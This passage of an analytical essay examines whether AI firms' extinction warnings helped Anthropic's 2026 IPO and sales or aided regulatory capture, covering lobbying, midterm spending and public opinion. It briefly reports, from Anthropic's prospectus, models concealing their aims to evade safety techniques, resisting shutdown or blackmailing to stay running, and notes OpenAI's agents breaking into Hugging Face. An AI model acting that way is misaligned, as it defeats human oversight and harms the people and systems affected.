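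A well-supported warning can still raise sales, and at first sight Anthropic's accounts suggest that this one did. *Anthropic-IPO*, a German report on the company's later share sale, gives revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, of which $17 billion came in the third quarter. *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) adds that the third quarter was 47 per cent above the second. The other two quarters follow:

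Second quarter: $17 billion ÷ 1.47 = about $11.6 billion

First quarter: $33.2 billion − $17 billion − $11.6 billion = about $4.6 billion

Anthropic's revenue grew by about 150 per cent in the quarter when it announced Mythos, and much more slowly in the next one. This is weak evidence that warnings raise sales, because most customers couldn't buy Mythos and the company was already growing very fast before April. Much of the demand was for Claude Code, which helps people write software. Mowshowitz attributes the slower third quarter to the quality of the models. He says customers disliked several of Anthropic's releases and OpenAI offered a strong competing model. He may be wrong about the details, but his explanation doesn't involve warnings.

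A better comparison would be with a similar model that its maker did not withhold, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comes close. OpenAI put it on general sale in April with safeguards against misuse, and AISI found that it did about as well as Mythos on hacking tests. If Anthropic gained more new business from Mythos than OpenAI did from GPT-5.5, after allowing for price and the companies' other products, the warning might explain some of the difference. Neither company publishes detailed enough sales figures to check this.

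In Washington the warning both helped and hurt Anthropic. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's worries about what Mythos could do to the financial system helped reopen contact between the company and the White House, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Anthropic badly needed that contact after a dispute with the Pentagon earlier in the year. But officials persuaded that a model is dangerous may also stop a company from selling it. The Commerce Department ordered Mythos's successor offline about two months after the announcement.

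### Anthropic's prospectus

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its first sale of shares to the public. A company must use its prospectus to tell investors about risk factors, the dangers that could harm its business. In September, Semafor had asked in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) how the lawyers would handle a risk factor as unusual as ending civilisation.

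Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's S-1 filing, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press story on Boston 25 News. SpaceX, which owns an AI company, gave them 38 of more than 250 pages for its own flotation in June. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company also acknowledged such concerns among its own staff, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It said that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, for example by concealing their aims.

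CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* highlights the risk that models might resist shutdown or blackmail people to keep themselves running. Anthropic also doubts it could insure itself against a catastrophe, because the damage might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover.

The number of pages listing risks is weak evidence of anything. Jay Ritter of the University of Florida, who studies IPOs, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. Shareholders can sue a company that left out a danger it knew about, and adding another page costs almost nothing, so lawyers include whatever they can think of. Listing a risk is therefore neither an admission nor advertising. Amodei had also been talking about extinction for years, so his lawyers could hardly have left it out.

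Most journalists treated Anthropic's IPO filing as extraordinary. Nolan called its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public, and PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put the sale and Amodei's warnings in the same headline. Mowshowitz, by contrast, thought the filing played the danger down "quite a lot". He says that it mentions existential risk only briefly, in the passive voice, and treats the problem of controlling AI mostly as a routine matter. In his view, the company wanted credit for a great mission while sounding as normal as possible.

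The two readings differ partly because journalists compared Anthropic with other companies that sell shares, almost none of which mention the end of humanity, while Mowshowitz compared the prospectus with what Anthropic's own people say elsewhere. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. That is much more alarming than saying that systems might pose risks if "misused, replicated, weaponized", a phrase that leaves out who would do these things.

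Mowshowitz's reading matters more for the advertising theory. If Anthropic's executives believed that talk of extinction attracted investors, a document written for investors was the place to use it, and they could have opened the founders' letter with it. Instead the founders wrote that anything as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good", and that they had started the company to gain its benefits and avoid its dangers. This counts against the idea that Anthropic deliberately uses fear to sell shares, though not conclusively, because lawyers tone down such documents and professional investors had already heard the stronger version by October.

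The letter does sell carefulness. The Associated Press says that enormous risk together with enormous potential is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, and that the company courts business customers by stressing safety. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, says he thinks the big companies' calls for caution are meant to please investors, and that by presenting themselves as the safest bet they can hold back smaller rivals. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. Rolfes gives no figures to support his judgement about motives. But in his account investors want reassurance, so a company attracts their money by seeming able to handle the danger, not merely by frightening them.

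A reputation for safety can also reduce sales, and the clearest example in the prospectus is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The company had refused to let the American military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass surveillance inside the United States and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon later labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the label in September. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could seriously damage its reputation whoever won, and that customers might delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts.

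This was a refusal to allow certain uses, which is different from a warning about extinction. A company could issue such warnings and still sell to the Pentagon. But both are part of the same public image, and a buyer who likes Anthropic's caution in one case may find it inconvenient in another. The company's legal form has a similar drawback. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to balance its shareholders' interests against the long-term good of humanity, which might lead some investors to pay less for its shares, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

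Anthropic also listed dangers it can't control. It said an accident at any AI company could bring public hostility and sweeping new rules that would hurt Anthropic's business. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*, took the document as a sign that the company was worried about regulation, and rightly so.

### The flotation

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The company had sold 980 million of them at $83 each, above the range of $70 to $78 it first announced. They opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17 per cent above the sale price. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* says that no previous flotation on record had raised as much, and puts the company's value at the close at about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion counting shares promised to employees.

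The company carried out the largest flotation in history two months after its head had called for slower AI development, and after it had told buyers in writing about existential risk. The sale shows only that these warnings didn't prevent a high price, which might have been the same or higher without them. Some people nevertheless infer that the warnings helped. Wilcox argues that Anthropic did not reach its valuation just by innovating more than its rivals, and blames "relentless, sci-fi warnings" for helping it to shape American policy.

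Sales growth is a more ordinary explanation, and the figures allow a rough check. In February 2026 Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. At the offer price in November, counting employees' shares, it was worth about $1.5 trillion, or four times as much. Over the same period its quarterly revenue rose from roughly $2 billion, at the end of 2025, to $17 billion:

$17 billion ÷ $2 billion = 8.5

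Revenue grew about twice as fast as the valuation, so investors were paying less for each dollar of Anthropic's sales in November than in February, although the warnings had become much louder in between. If the warnings raised that price, other factors lowered it by more. This comparison is crude, because investors usually pay less per dollar of sales as a company gets bigger, and Anthropic had also promised to spend about $900 billion, mostly on computing. But it shows no rise in the price per dollar of sales that the warnings might explain.

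The investors' estimates during the autumn also followed the financial news. In early October, prospective buyers thought the company might be worth up to $2 trillion, according to The Paypers. After a company briefing on its finances later that month, they lowered the figure to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion. On 5 November the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies on the exchange, fell by 6.4 per cent, and they began to discuss $1.2 trillion or $1.3 trillion. The first cut came in the same month as the prospectus, but that timing does not show that the 93 pages of risks caused it, just as a rise after a warning would not show that the warning raised the estimate.

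Some investors bought shares for reasons unrelated to Anthropic's message. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) cites an estimate that index funds, which have to hold whatever is in a stock market index, would buy up to 30 per cent of the shares on offer by the end of the year. Lukas Muehlbauer of the research firm IPOX thought some investors didn't want to miss a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Most of them sell Anthropic chips or computing, so they would have had an interest in its success whatever Amodei said about extinction.

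SpaceX was worth around $1.8 trillion when it listed in June, according to Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Warren Warns AI Giant*, and it didn't present itself as a guardian of AI safety. A company can evidently reach this size without such a message. But comparing SpaceX with Anthropic can't isolate the effect of a warning, because SpaceX also has rockets and satellites, and its owner, Elon Musk, has been warning about AI for longer than Anthropic has existed.

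### Public opinion and officials' reactions

Customers and voters can react differently from investors. In *AI CEOs are scaring America*, published in March, Axios argues that making AI look immensely powerful helps companies raise funds but frightens consumers. It cites an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters in which only 26 per cent had a positive view of AI, making it less popular than ICE, the agency that arrests and deports immigrants. Several heads of AI companies admitted privately that they feared a movement to ban AI by the 2028 election.

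By October most Americans thought AI did society more harm than good, according to a poll cited in Dir.bg's *Вашингтон към лидерите на ИИ индустрията*, a Bulgarian summary of later Axios reporting. A 2025 Stanford report found that more than 80 per cent of people in China were optimistic about AI, compared with 39 per cent of Americans.

These polls make it hard to argue that warnings have won over the public, but they don't show that warnings turned people against AI. Americans had plenty of other reasons to dislike it, such as news of lost jobs and data centres going up near their homes. Some of the best-known warnings were also about jobs, so someone who dislikes AI because of what Amodei said may not have been thinking about extinction. Sales still kept rising, since the people who buy AI for companies aren't a random sample of voters.

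Officials reacted in ways that should worry a company planning to sell shares. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that Anthropic's flotation must be paused until someone had investigated Coxon's claims, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Sacks supports rapid AI development and has called the warnings fearmongering, so he may have been calling Anthropic's bluff. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz, who usually advocates racing China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that guardrails were needed.

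In October Republican Senator Bernie Moreno sent Amodei a letter calling his comments "panic-inducing". *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) describes the letter as an attack on Amodei's alarmism before the flotation. Later that month Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted the prospectus's words about existential risk back at Amodei. She objected that millions of people with pensions in index funds would soon own shares in Anthropic without having chosen to. Moreno thinks the warnings are overdone and Warren takes them seriously, so a warning can evidently make trouble for a company both with politicians who believe it and with those who don't.

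The general irritation became public on 24 October, two days before the prospectus. Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that people close to the White House and Congress saw the AI industry's leaders as a growing political liability. Even officials who favoured AI wanted its founders to be quiet and build their products safely. According to the passage reproduced in Political Wire's *AI Leaders Become a Political Liability* (2026), the founders' talk of catastrophe and conscious machines was turning a difficult debate about rules into "an impossible moral panic".

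Officials particularly disliked hearing the same executives promise universal prosperity and warn of human extinction, according to Dir.bg. Senator John Curtis said he could hardly imagine a group more cut off from the lives of ordinary Americans. Many of the complaints came from unnamed sources, and politicians have a motive to criticise unpopular industries in an election year. But many of the critics wanted the companies to succeed and thought the warnings were bad for business.

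Most of the harm that warnings threatened to do to AI companies had not occurred by November. Anthropic sold its shares on schedule, and Business Standard's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described in September how Congress and the White House were resisting the executives' calls for oversight. The exception was the Commerce Department's order in June, which stopped Anthropic from selling its two best models. In terms of the table above, companies mostly faced a government that ignored warnings, so the warnings did them little harm. The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections may make warnings more harmful to the companies.

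### How economists could test the claim

The experiment with purchasing managers described earlier would measure how a warning affects customers. Evidence about investors is now simpler to get, because since 19 November Anthropic has had a share price that changes from minute to minute.

Economists measure the effect of news on a share price with an event study. They start by working out how the share usually moves with the market. If Anthropic's shares tend to move 1.5 times as much as the market, and the market falls by 1 per cent on the day Amodei gives a warning, they would expect the shares to fall by 1.5 per cent. If the shares fall by only 0.5 per cent, the remaining difference is the "abnormal" return:

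−0.5 − (1.5 × −1) = +1 per cent

One such day would prove nothing, because the shares also move for reasons that have nothing to do with the market or the warning. Suppose that these other movements are typically about 4 per cent a day. The uncertainty in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of days, so after 64 warnings it would be:

4 ÷ √64 = 0.5 per cent

An average gain of 1 per cent would then be twice the uncertainty, about the usual minimum for taking a result seriously. Researchers would need to exclude days when Anthropic announced a new model or reported earnings, and to separate warnings about jobs from warnings about extinction. They would also have to say in advance which statements count, so that they could not pick the days that suited them.

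Researchers should also look at warnings from outsiders such as Geoffrey Hinton. If his warnings raised Anthropic's share price as much as Amodei's, investors would be responding to the message, whoever gave it. If only Amodei's did, they would more likely be responding to what he knows about unreleased models. Even a 1 per cent effect would matter, because 1 per cent of Anthropic's value at its first close is about $18 billion, but it would be too small to detect from a single day's trading.

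## Do the warnings draw attention from present harms or favour large companies in regulation?

Warnings of catastrophe could do harm even if they didn't help companies sell shares or subscriptions. Critics on the left often say that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. Critics on the right more often say that it helps the largest companies obtain rules that smaller ones can't afford to follow. The two claims conflict to some extent, because a government distracted from present harms would leave companies alone rather than impose rules that favour the largest. Both could be true if politicians neglected present harms while passing laws about future catastrophes that suited large companies.

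### The argument that extinction talk distracts

In March 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and three colleagues wrote a response to the pause letter for DAIR, the research institute she founded. They accused AI companies of exploiting workers, taking people's data, flooding the world with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gebru, at a digital rights conference that June, described the extinction story as a diversion by people who had invested heavily in AI companies. An essay on the website Flux suggests that companies point to a hypothetical threat because doing so requires them to sacrifice far less than dealing with present harms would.

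Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from press interviews, editorials and blog posts like this:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects:
   - it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
   - technology executives dominate the public debate on AI policy while arguing that they should regulate themselves;
   - AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks;
   - politicians concentrate their proposals on AI that may exist one day.
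2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes now.
3. So it distracts from the harms AI causes now.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about whether the premises are true. Swoboda and colleagues find little support for them. Risto Uuk, one of the seven authors, has a stake in the answer because he works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

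They reply to the claim about hype and investment by suggesting that ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the worry. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, just as the warnings became prominent. If ChatGPT excited investors and frightened scientists, investment and worry would have risen together even if no investor had read a warning. The timing supports this, because Microsoft announced its $10 billion partnership with OpenAI two months before the pause letter. But the paper's claim that there is no evidence of warnings raising investment goes too far, since Yudkowsky's conference helped DeepMind meet its first major investor in 2010. The warnings could also have added to a boom that ChatGPT started.

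The paper points out that business leaders also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks. Their influence comes from money and doesn't depend on talk of extinction. The evidence that companies still discuss present harms is weaker. Google took Gemini's image generator offline in February 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. Google had to respond to an embarrassment of that size, so the case doesn't show what its executives prefer to talk about.

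Warnings about catastrophic risks have not stopped politicians from addressing present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several laws on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models. The veto is a less convincing example than the order, because the legislature had already spent months on the bill and passed it.

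Even if all four effects are real, they don't necessarily distract from present harms. More investment could pay for work on both present and future harms. But Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, a regulator worried about discrimination might make companies remove biased material from their training data, while one worried about losing control of AI might think this useless.

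### Experiments with headlines

The best direct test of whether the warnings distract from present harms is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, none of whom took part twice. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The samples were balanced for ideology and gender.

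Participants in one group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read five about AI's immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style the same across groups.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on whether AI could cause them, how likely they were within ten years and how much they would matter. The table gives the effect of the existential headlines. The adjusted p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many hypotheses the researchers tested. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

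| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
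| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven ratings of immediate harm rose, though only one rise was significant. If the headlines distracted people, these ratings should have fallen. The seventh, the second study's rating of how much immediate harms would matter, fell by 0.42 points, which narrowly missed significance. The third study did not reproduce that fall, and the unweighted average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale. Participants in the third study also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

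The paper's title therefore slightly overstates the result. The experiments found no consistent distraction, but they can't rule out a small one. Hoes is more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically distract from present problems.

The design has other limits. Everyone in the control group had already lived through a year of news about extinction, so the experiments measure the effect of reading five more headlines. They also measure what individuals worry about, while Gebru's complaint is largely about institutions. A participant can rate both dangers highly, but a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose between them.

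### What governments worked on

Governments did discuss existential risk from AI in 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a Nature editorial that called for less talk of doomsday, mentions discussions in the White House and Downing Street before Britain's AI Safety Summit that November. Swoboda and colleagues defend the summit's emphasis on existential risk by pointing out that climate summits put global warming ahead of air pollution. The comparison won't persuade critics, who deny that extinction is to AI what warming is to the climate.

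The clearest case of a public body setting aside present harms is also British. When the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Extinction warnings had helped to create the institute, but they probably weren't the main reason for narrowing its work, because the government used the new name to stress crime and national security.

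American bills on the most advanced models are narrow too. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that they all cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that AI commits with little human control. The European Union's rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights. A hiring program that rejects qualified women would fall outside the American bills, though other laws may cover it.

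Elsewhere in American politics, concerns about AI's present harms gained support in 2026, even after a September full of extinction warnings. *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (in the newsletter HR NEWS, 2026) attributes the backlash against data centres more to electricity bills than to abstract fears. Representative Valerie Foushee, who had help from a group funded by safety advocates, promised to regulate chatbots. If extinction warnings pushed other complaints aside, the effect should have appeared that autumn, and these cases suggest it did not.

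Evidence about funders and newsrooms is weaker. Swoboda and colleagues cite continued funding for AI ethics organisations and steady or growing Google searches for AI ethics. But the organisations might have received more money without the competition, and search data don't show what editors chose to print. It remains plausible that the warnings distracted particular institutions, but there is little sign of this in public opinion or in politics as a whole.

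### The case for regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. The Townhall column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never approved a new major airline.

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a frenzy of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Sacks is a venture capitalist, so he has an interest in start-ups himself.

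David Sacks developed the charge in a post of 13 September 2026, reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). Amodei had just proposed that the leading companies slow down together, and Altman had agreed. Sacks told them to go ahead, arguing that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly on the most advanced AI and so didn't need anyone's permission, a suspension of competition law or an approval process that would override their liability for faulty products. He also denied that METR, which Amodei had suggested as an outside evaluator, was independent of Anthropic's investors and staff. He wrote that the companies would earn goodwill by slowing down, but that if they refused, everyone would know the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

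The economic part of the case is that fixed compliance costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue. Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg saying in 2018 that a company as large as Facebook had the resources to comply with new rules, while a smaller one might struggle. An audit costing $10 million a year (an invented figure) would take half the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million, but only about 0.03 per cent of Anthropic's revenue from the first nine months of 2026.

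Whether regulation favours large companies depends on whom it covers. Anthropic's June 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential* would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and only if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on research. Start-ups below these thresholds would pay nothing. A company just over the revenue threshold would spend 2 per cent of its revenue on the required audit, so medium-sized rivals would be at a disadvantage. Legislators could also lower the revenue threshold later.

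Companies that release open models have a different complaint. They publish a model's parameters for anyone to download, so they can't later withdraw the model or supervise its users. A law that lets a court suspend a model, or holds developers responsible for what others do with it, burdens them much more than a company that keeps its model on its own computers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this complaint in October 2023, when he accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of lobbying against open research. A start-up exempt from the law could still be harmed if it had built its product on Meta's model.

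This is the strongest part of the capture argument, but it doesn't establish anyone's motive, because a sincere safety advocate would also worry about a dangerous model that nobody can recall.

Critics use "capture" for at least three kinds of conduct. A company may seek rules that burden its rivals, resist rules that would burden itself, or accept rules at its own expense. Sacks's charge holds only if the company is seeking an advantage over its rivals. A company that only wanted to avoid rules would do better to call its products safe.

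### OpenAI's record

OpenAI supported regulation in general while resisting specific rules. In May 2023 Altman told the Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful models. A month later Time magazine published documents showing that in 2022 OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken the draft AI Act. OpenAI had argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not "high-risk" in themselves, a label that would have brought strict duties. The text that the European Parliament approved that June did not apply the label to all such systems. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for the same thing, so the outcome can't be attributed to OpenAI alone.

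OpenAI also opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, saying that such rules should come from the federal government. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, which would have exempted nearly all of OpenAI's smaller rivals. If OpenAI had wanted a law that applied only to the largest companies, it would have had no reason to oppose this one. Its opposition looks like ordinary resistance to regulation.

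OpenAI later became more accommodating. It said it could live with SB 53, California's milder successor to the vetoed bill, according to The Decoder. In June 2026 it published its own blueprint for a federal law, with audits and tests for severe risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint's main requirements depend on unstated prerequisites. OpenAI still wanted regulation only at the federal level that June, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

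On 9 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national rules and endorsed four pending California bills. *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* (2026), from the partisan newsletter Malone News, emphasises his remark that the "policy window" was open and OpenAI intended to use it. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, so the company may have changed its mind about the danger, or decided that rules were coming and it should help write them. No federal law has yet tested how much of a burden OpenAI will accept.

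### Anthropic's record

Anthropic's conduct is more mixed. In July 2024 it asked California's legislators to remove the parts of SB 1047 that allowed enforcement before any harm had occurred. After they amended the bill, Amodei told Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. In June 2025 Amodei opposed a Republican plan to ban state AI laws for ten years, according to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push to stop states*, although a ban would have spared his company some trouble.

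Anthropic then endorsed SB 53, which protects whistleblowers and makes large developers answer for their published safety commitments. It acknowledged that the law would formalise what it and other leading companies already did. Supporting the law required little of Anthropic, but the law can't have hurt rivals much either, since Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar practices.

Under the stronger June 2026 proposal, the government could block dangerous models and impose penalties tied to worldwide revenue. Such penalties are largest for the companies with the highest revenue, unlike a fixed cost, which is hardest on small companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* notes that only a few companies would meet the proposal's criteria.

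In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing lawmakers a draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

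Zeteo took this to mean that Anthropic thinks an AI model should be allowed to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people. That is unfair, because a threshold for banning a model in advance doesn't make smaller harms legal. The number is also normal for American bills, which CSIS says generally define a catastrophe as more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damage. The word "imminent" may matter more, since a government could find it very hard to prove that harm was imminent before anything had gone wrong.

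Other clauses suited Anthropic. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have had to ask a federal judge to suspend a model, and no other agency could have suspended one. In June the government had forced Anthropic to suspend its best models for nearly three weeks, and the draft would have made that harder to repeat. It would also have overridden some state laws, including California's. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable". He said it was more than other leading companies had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House.

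Amodei took a tougher line in his next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed five principles for legislation on 30 November. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese summary, reports that he wanted federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed in many areas. He also wanted to keep existing liability, which weakens Townhall's complaint that his September essay ignored liability. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, on thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz likewise reads him as opposing broad federal override of state laws.

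One of the principles would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next one, which could put Anthropic at a considerable disadvantage. Townhall's columnist estimates that the best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If the wait applied only to the leading companies, a single 90-day delay could remove up to three-quarters of that lead. A company trying to hold back its rivals would be unlikely to choose this rule unless it expected them to have to wait too.

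Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, without any law requiring it. This partly passes the test Sacks had set in September, though six weeks is a short delay and Anthropic's smaller research projects continued. According to the partisan site Freedom Bunker (2026), Sacks still replied that the capture "could not be more obvious" and asked whether Amodei knew what his lobbyists were pushing for. His question about the lobbyists was fair, because the October draft and the November essay differ on state laws.

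Critics on the left thought the essay was too weak. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligent AI, responded, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

The clearest case of Anthropic seeking rules that burden competitors is its support for limits on exports of advanced chips to China. Amodei has lobbied the Commerce Department and testified to Congress in favour of them, according to Wilcox (2026), *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*. The limits hold back Chinese AI companies, including makers of open models, and cost Anthropic almost nothing. Many American officials want them for military reasons, so Amodei's support doesn't prove that he is motivated by profit, but the policy fits both his interests and his warnings.

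### Money in the 2026 elections

In the midterm elections, money from large AI companies went to two well-funded networks that opposed each other. If the warnings were a joint plan by these companies to obtain favourable rules, their money should have gone to the same side.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | One light set of federal rules | Stricter rules |
| Main named donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman | Anthropic |
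| Money raised | $125 million by the end of 2025 | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

The spending and results figures come from NDTV Profit, and the $80 million figure comes from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). The success rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats.

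Anthropic gave Public First's policy arm $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. The company said the July money could not be used to influence elections, according to CNA's *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group*. But money for policy work lets a group spend more of its other donations on candidates, so the restriction has less effect than it seems to. Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* reports that Amodei personally gave $1 million and Anthropic employees another $2.15 million in one quarter.

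On the other side, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts political giving by Andreessen and Horowitz at $116 million and by Brockman and his wife at $50 million, mostly to help Republicans. These totals include money for groups other than Leading the Future. Brockman is OpenAI's president but gave as an individual. OpenAI says it is independent of Leading the Future, but the Los Angeles Times reports that the company's policy chief was involved in conceiving the group. While OpenAI was asking for national rules in September, its president was one of the largest donors to a network that wanted those rules to be light.

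Meta also funded opposition to regulation. It had opposed SB 1047 and planned to spend $65 million on state elections through two groups of its own, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Nothing in its record suggests that it wanted safety laws to hold back smaller rivals, despite Zuckerberg's comments in 2018.

The fiercest contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law, while Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost, but OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. In Florida, Leading the Future's network spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor, but he then endorsed state AI rules that its donors opposed.

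Companies that want to block AI rules have an advantage in Washington that spending totals don't capture. A federal AI law generally needs 60 votes in the Senate, a majority in the House and the president's signature. Congress had passed no such law by the November elections. Anthropic would have to win at every stage to get rules that favour it, while its opponents could block them at any stage, for example by persuading 41 senators.

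## Were the expectations inflated?

Warnings of catastrophe are hype only if the expectations behind them go beyond the evidence. One way to check is to examine forecasts whose deadlines have passed. A single miss proves little, because careful forecasters are sometimes wrong. But if a group's forecasts keep missing in the same direction, its members were probably claiming more than they knew.

### What makes a forecast scoreable

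A forecast needs a date, a probability, and a measure that people who disagree would apply in the same way. Sam Altman's remark that the world could possibly see superintelligence "in a few thousand days", reported by Fortune (2025), has none of these. A few thousand days could mean 2,000, which is about five and a half years, or 5,000, which is nearly fourteen. Altman gave no test for superintelligence, and because he said only that it was possible, he would not be proved wrong if it didn't happen.

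The probability matters because some predictions are much easier than others. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the industry, graded the 69 forecasts it made between 2018 and 2025 and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Few commentators check their own record so openly, but without probabilities nobody can tell whether a hit rate of 48 per cent is good.

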